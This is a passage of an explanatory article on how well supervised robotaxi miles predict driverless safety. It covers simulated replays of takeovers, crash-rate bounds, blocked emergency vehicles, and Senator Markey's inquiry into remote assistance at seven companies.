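The immobilization rule leaves out cars that wait a long time and then drive on. During the San Francisco power cut, more than 96% of the 1,593 long stops ended that way, so fewer than 64 would have met the definition. Companies must report how long an immobilized car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. Until now, the DMV has learned of such stops only from social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly.

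### Replaying takeovers in simulation

Developers reply that they can find out what a takeover prevented. The car records what its sensors detected and what its software planned. Engineers load the recording into a simulator, remove the human's intervention, let the software keep driving and check whether it hits anything. If the method works, they can use supervised miles to learn how the software would have done alone.

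Let R be the supervised injury crash rate per million miles, t the number of takeovers per million miles, and s the share of takeovers that would have ended in an injury crash. The rate without a driver is then

a = R + st.

A hypothetical fleet with 1 injury crash and 1,000 takeovers in 10 million miles has an R of 0.1 and a t of 100. If the simulator predicts that 30 of the takeovers prevented a crash, s is 0.03 and a is 3.1, a little better than Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77. But if the simulator missed a prevented crash in 20 of the other 970 takeovers, or about 2% of them, a is 5.1 and the software is clearly worse than people.

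A simulation in the Tempe investigation illustrates what such a replay assumes. Volvo modelled what its own emergency braking would have done if Uber had left it on, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's speed and angle. According to the NTSB, the simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally and that the woman kept walking in a straight line at a constant speed. In the 17 simulations without a collision, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear of it. If she had frozen, some of those could have ended in collisions. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, later repeated the scene on a track with a motorised dummy, and the Volvo stopped in time or slowed greatly. This is a useful check on the simulation, but it also didn't test what would happen if the pedestrian froze.

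Volvo simulated a fairly simple scene, with one pedestrian on an otherwise clear road. A merge is harder to simulate because other drivers respond to what the car does. The recording shows how they responded to the human who took over, so engineers have to model how they would have responded to the software. They also have to generate what the cameras would have recorded from positions the car never reached. The longer the simulation runs after the takeover, the more it depends on the model rather than on recorded data.

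Cautious safety drivers make this worse, because when they take over well before a difficult junction, engineers have to simulate the entire crossing. Waiting until the last moment gives engineers much better data but puts other people's lives at greater risk.

### What changes when the driver leaves

Even a perfect replay would show only whether the car would have crashed. The driver also does work that never appears in a crash count.

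When a self-driving car can't handle a situation, a safety driver may take over for a few seconds, but a car without one can block a lane. In January 2023, San Francisco's transport authority described 911 calls about robotaxis stopped for anything from minutes to hours. The authority thought the reports covered only a fraction of such stops, because most came late at night, when few people were around to notice, according to the California State Assembly.

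A driver can also take over if the software shuts down. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its automated system switching off. The system shut down because a diagnostic check wrongly flagged a tiny rounding error as a wrong position. The DMV revoked the company's permit and later reinstated it on condition that a safety driver be in the car. If an alert safety driver had been in the car, the same fault might have led only to another disengagement.

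Passengers behave differently when nobody is in charge. They may leave a door ajar, fall asleep or refuse to get out. A safety driver deals with these problems so easily that they don't appear in the data, but in a driverless car somebody has to handle them remotely. Strangers can interfere too. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, a problem that a safety driver would have solved by getting out and removing the cone.

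Police and firefighters are used to giving orders to a person, but a driverless car has to understand their gestures, or they have to reach its operator. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer emergency workers' calls within 30 seconds and provide a way to override the vehicle manually. Officials can also close an area electronically, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes.

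These rules respond to real problems. CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* notes that San Francisco's fire department has repeatedly complained about driverless cars entering emergency zones. When the DMV barred Waymo from freeways in November, it called the cars an "imminent hazard", according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026). One of the cars had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles. A safety driver would probably have stopped for them, and the company would have recorded a takeover.

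California is also introducing a penalty for blocking emergency crews, but only after 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). The two minutes that a Waymo car held up an ambulance in Austin would fall far below that limit. A company could avoid these fines and still cause delays that matter to a patient.

After a crash, a human driver can get out and look under the car. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in 2023 had nobody aboard to do that. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey that its cars will pull over after a collision whether or not staff confirm the collision, but didn't explain how the cars check that nobody is underneath. Supervised miles provide almost no evidence of whether that check works, because crashes are rare and a safety driver would normally take over after one.

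### Senator Markey's investigation of remote assistance

Remote assistants do some of the driver's work. In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions about them to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office reported the findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The senator also published the seven companies' replies, including *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), the letter from the truck developer Aurora.

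| Company | Where the remote staff work | One-way delay in milliseconds | Can staff drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140, at worst 500 | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 from the car, 80 to it | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 | No |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not given | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 from the US, 250 from the Philippines | No |
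| Zoox | United States | At worst 333 | No |

#### Delay

Markey's office argues that every millisecond counts when a car needs guidance in a dangerous situation, and cites research finding that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving unsafe. It acknowledges that nobody has established how long a delay would make remote assistance dangerous.

Milliseconds of delay probably matter little when an assistant is only giving advice. Waymo says an answer usually takes seconds, including the time the assistant needs to read the question and decide. A car at 30 mph travels 44 feet per second, so no assistant could prevent a collision by answering, and Waymo says that isn't their job. It matters more that the car behaves safely while it waits. Aurora says its trucks would pull off the freeway if nobody answered.

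Delay matters more for Tesla, whose staff may steer the car remotely. If the signal took 300 milliseconds in each direction and the person took half a second to react, a car at 10 mph would travel about 16 feet between an event and the response to it. Tesla did not give its delay, but it says that staff can start driving only when the car is stationary and the connection is good.

#### Advice and remote driving

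Tesla's staff can change a car's path, nudge it forwards or backwards, and reboot its systems. In its letter, Tesla describes direct control as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to arrive. This is sensible for the people stuck behind the car, but miles that a person steered remotely aren't driverless in the usual sense, and Tesla doesn't publish how many there are.

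The distinction can also be slight at other companies. Waymo's staff suggest paths around obstacles. They can also prompt a car stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

#### Who the assistants are

Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at a time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. About half of its assistants work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. Waymo trains them in local American road rules and assigns complex tasks, such as responding to collisions, to a team in the United States. Markey's office calls the lack of US licences an unprecedented risk.

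A US licence is a reasonable minimum for a remote assistant, but it wouldn't guarantee that the assistant knows the traffic rules where the car is. States differ even on when drivers must stop for a school bus, and Waymo's American assistants in Arizona and Michigan also help cars in other states.

In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance programme, visited one of its centres and confirmed that the programme followed the industry's best practice. The audit is evidence that Waymo trains its assistants properly and that they don't drive the cars, but it doesn't show how often the cars need their help.

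### How often the cars get help

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles receive help. May Mobility said its numbers would mislead because companies don't measure them in a standard way. Waymo called its rate a trade secret and said the rate wasn't important for understanding the system's performance, because its cars resolve most of their requests for help before anyone answers.

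Those are reasons to publish more detail rather than nothing. A company could report how many requests for help its cars made, how many answers changed what a car did, and how many cars would have stayed stuck without an answer. Waymo already records its requests by city and time of day to plan staffing.

Motional released one figure, the share of its remote sessions that helped a car around an unusual stationary obstacle. That share fell from about 90% in 2022 to about 6% now. Motional's software has probably improved at handling such obstacles, but the share could also have fallen because other kinds of request became more common. The drop doesn't show whether the cars need less help overall.

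Waymo's staffing figures put a rough upper limit on how much remote help its cars can get. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. If the cars average 15 mph (an assumption), their 4 million weekly miles take about 267,000 hours. Assistants working without pause could cover only about 4% of that time, so they can't be secretly driving the fleet. But if each request took 30 seconds, they could answer 1.4 million a week, or one every 2.8 miles. The true number is probably far lower, and some requests only ask whether a car is clean. The staffing figures therefore don't show whether the cars rarely need help or need it on most trips.

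The number matters for expansion. If 840 cars ask for help at the same moment, 70 assistants who take 30 seconds per answer need six minutes to answer them all. The San Francisco power cut caused such a backlog. A bill by California state senator Dave Cortese would limit how many vehicles one remote operator may monitor, according to CBS News. A fixed ratio is easy to enforce, but the right ratio depends on how often cars ask for help, which the companies won't disclose.

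### Whether the car is still the driver

Markey's office argues that a car that often needs human guidance relies on people even if nobody steers it remotely, and that this undermines its maker's claim of autonomy. Waymo answers that its assistants don't watch the cars, and that the car controls its own driving and can reject their advice. In one of Waymo's examples, an assistant proposed a path, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter that path.

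Waymo is right by SAE's definitions, which don't count advice as driving. The car's ability to reject advice also protects against physical hazards it can detect itself. That ability offers less protection when the car requests help with something it can't determine. In Austin, a Waymo car passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it a wrong answer. The car had requested help because its software was uncertain, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

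Markey's office says all seven companies gave assurances that their systems would ignore dangerous advice, and it uses this case to question those assurances. Tesla's letter, however, describes limits on speed and connection quality but doesn't plainly claim that its cars reject unsafe suggestions. The office also asks whether delay or the lack of a US licence contributed to the Austin error. Neither would readily explain a wrong answer about whether lights were flashing on a bus that had already stopped.

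Waymo's low injury crash rate includes the effect of every answer from its remote assistants, good and bad, so one mistaken answer doesn't show that remote advice makes the cars dangerous overall. But if Waymo employed fewer assistants, or expanded to a city where cars needed help much more often, the past crash rate would be a weaker guide to future safety. Most unanswered requests would probably lead to stalls instead of crashes, because the cars usually wait when their software is uncertain.

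### What supervised miles can support

Supervised miles are very useful for finding faults. Each takeover shows engineers a situation that the software may have handled badly, with much less harm than a crash would cause.

Supervised miles can also show that a system isn't ready. Companies use safety drivers because they prevent more crashes than they cause, so the software alone would probably crash at least as often as the supervised fleet does. If a supervised fleet has 6 injury crashes per million miles on streets where human drivers have 3.77, the company shouldn't remove the safety driver. The same is true if safety drivers often had to take over to prevent obvious collisions, even if the fleet has never had a crash.

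A low crash rate under supervision doesn't by itself show that the car would be safe alone, so a company also needs to count takeovers. Setting s to 1 in the formula for a, which assumes that every takeover prevented an injury crash, gives an upper limit on the software's own crash rate. If drivers took over only once in 500,000 miles for any reason, and the fleet had 0.2 injury crashes per million miles, the software alone would have at most about 2.2 per million miles. That would be good evidence without any simulation, provided the fleet had driven enough miles to measure both rates, on routes like those of the planned service. With one takeover every 10,000 miles, the limit rises to about 100 per million miles, and the claim depends almost entirely on simulated replays of the takeovers.

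No number of supervised miles can show how often an empty car will block a street, whether it will follow a firefighter's directions, or what it will do when an injured person is under it. A company can rehearse these situations on a track with the driver's seat empty, but it can measure how often they occur only after it starts driving on public roads without anyone in the car.
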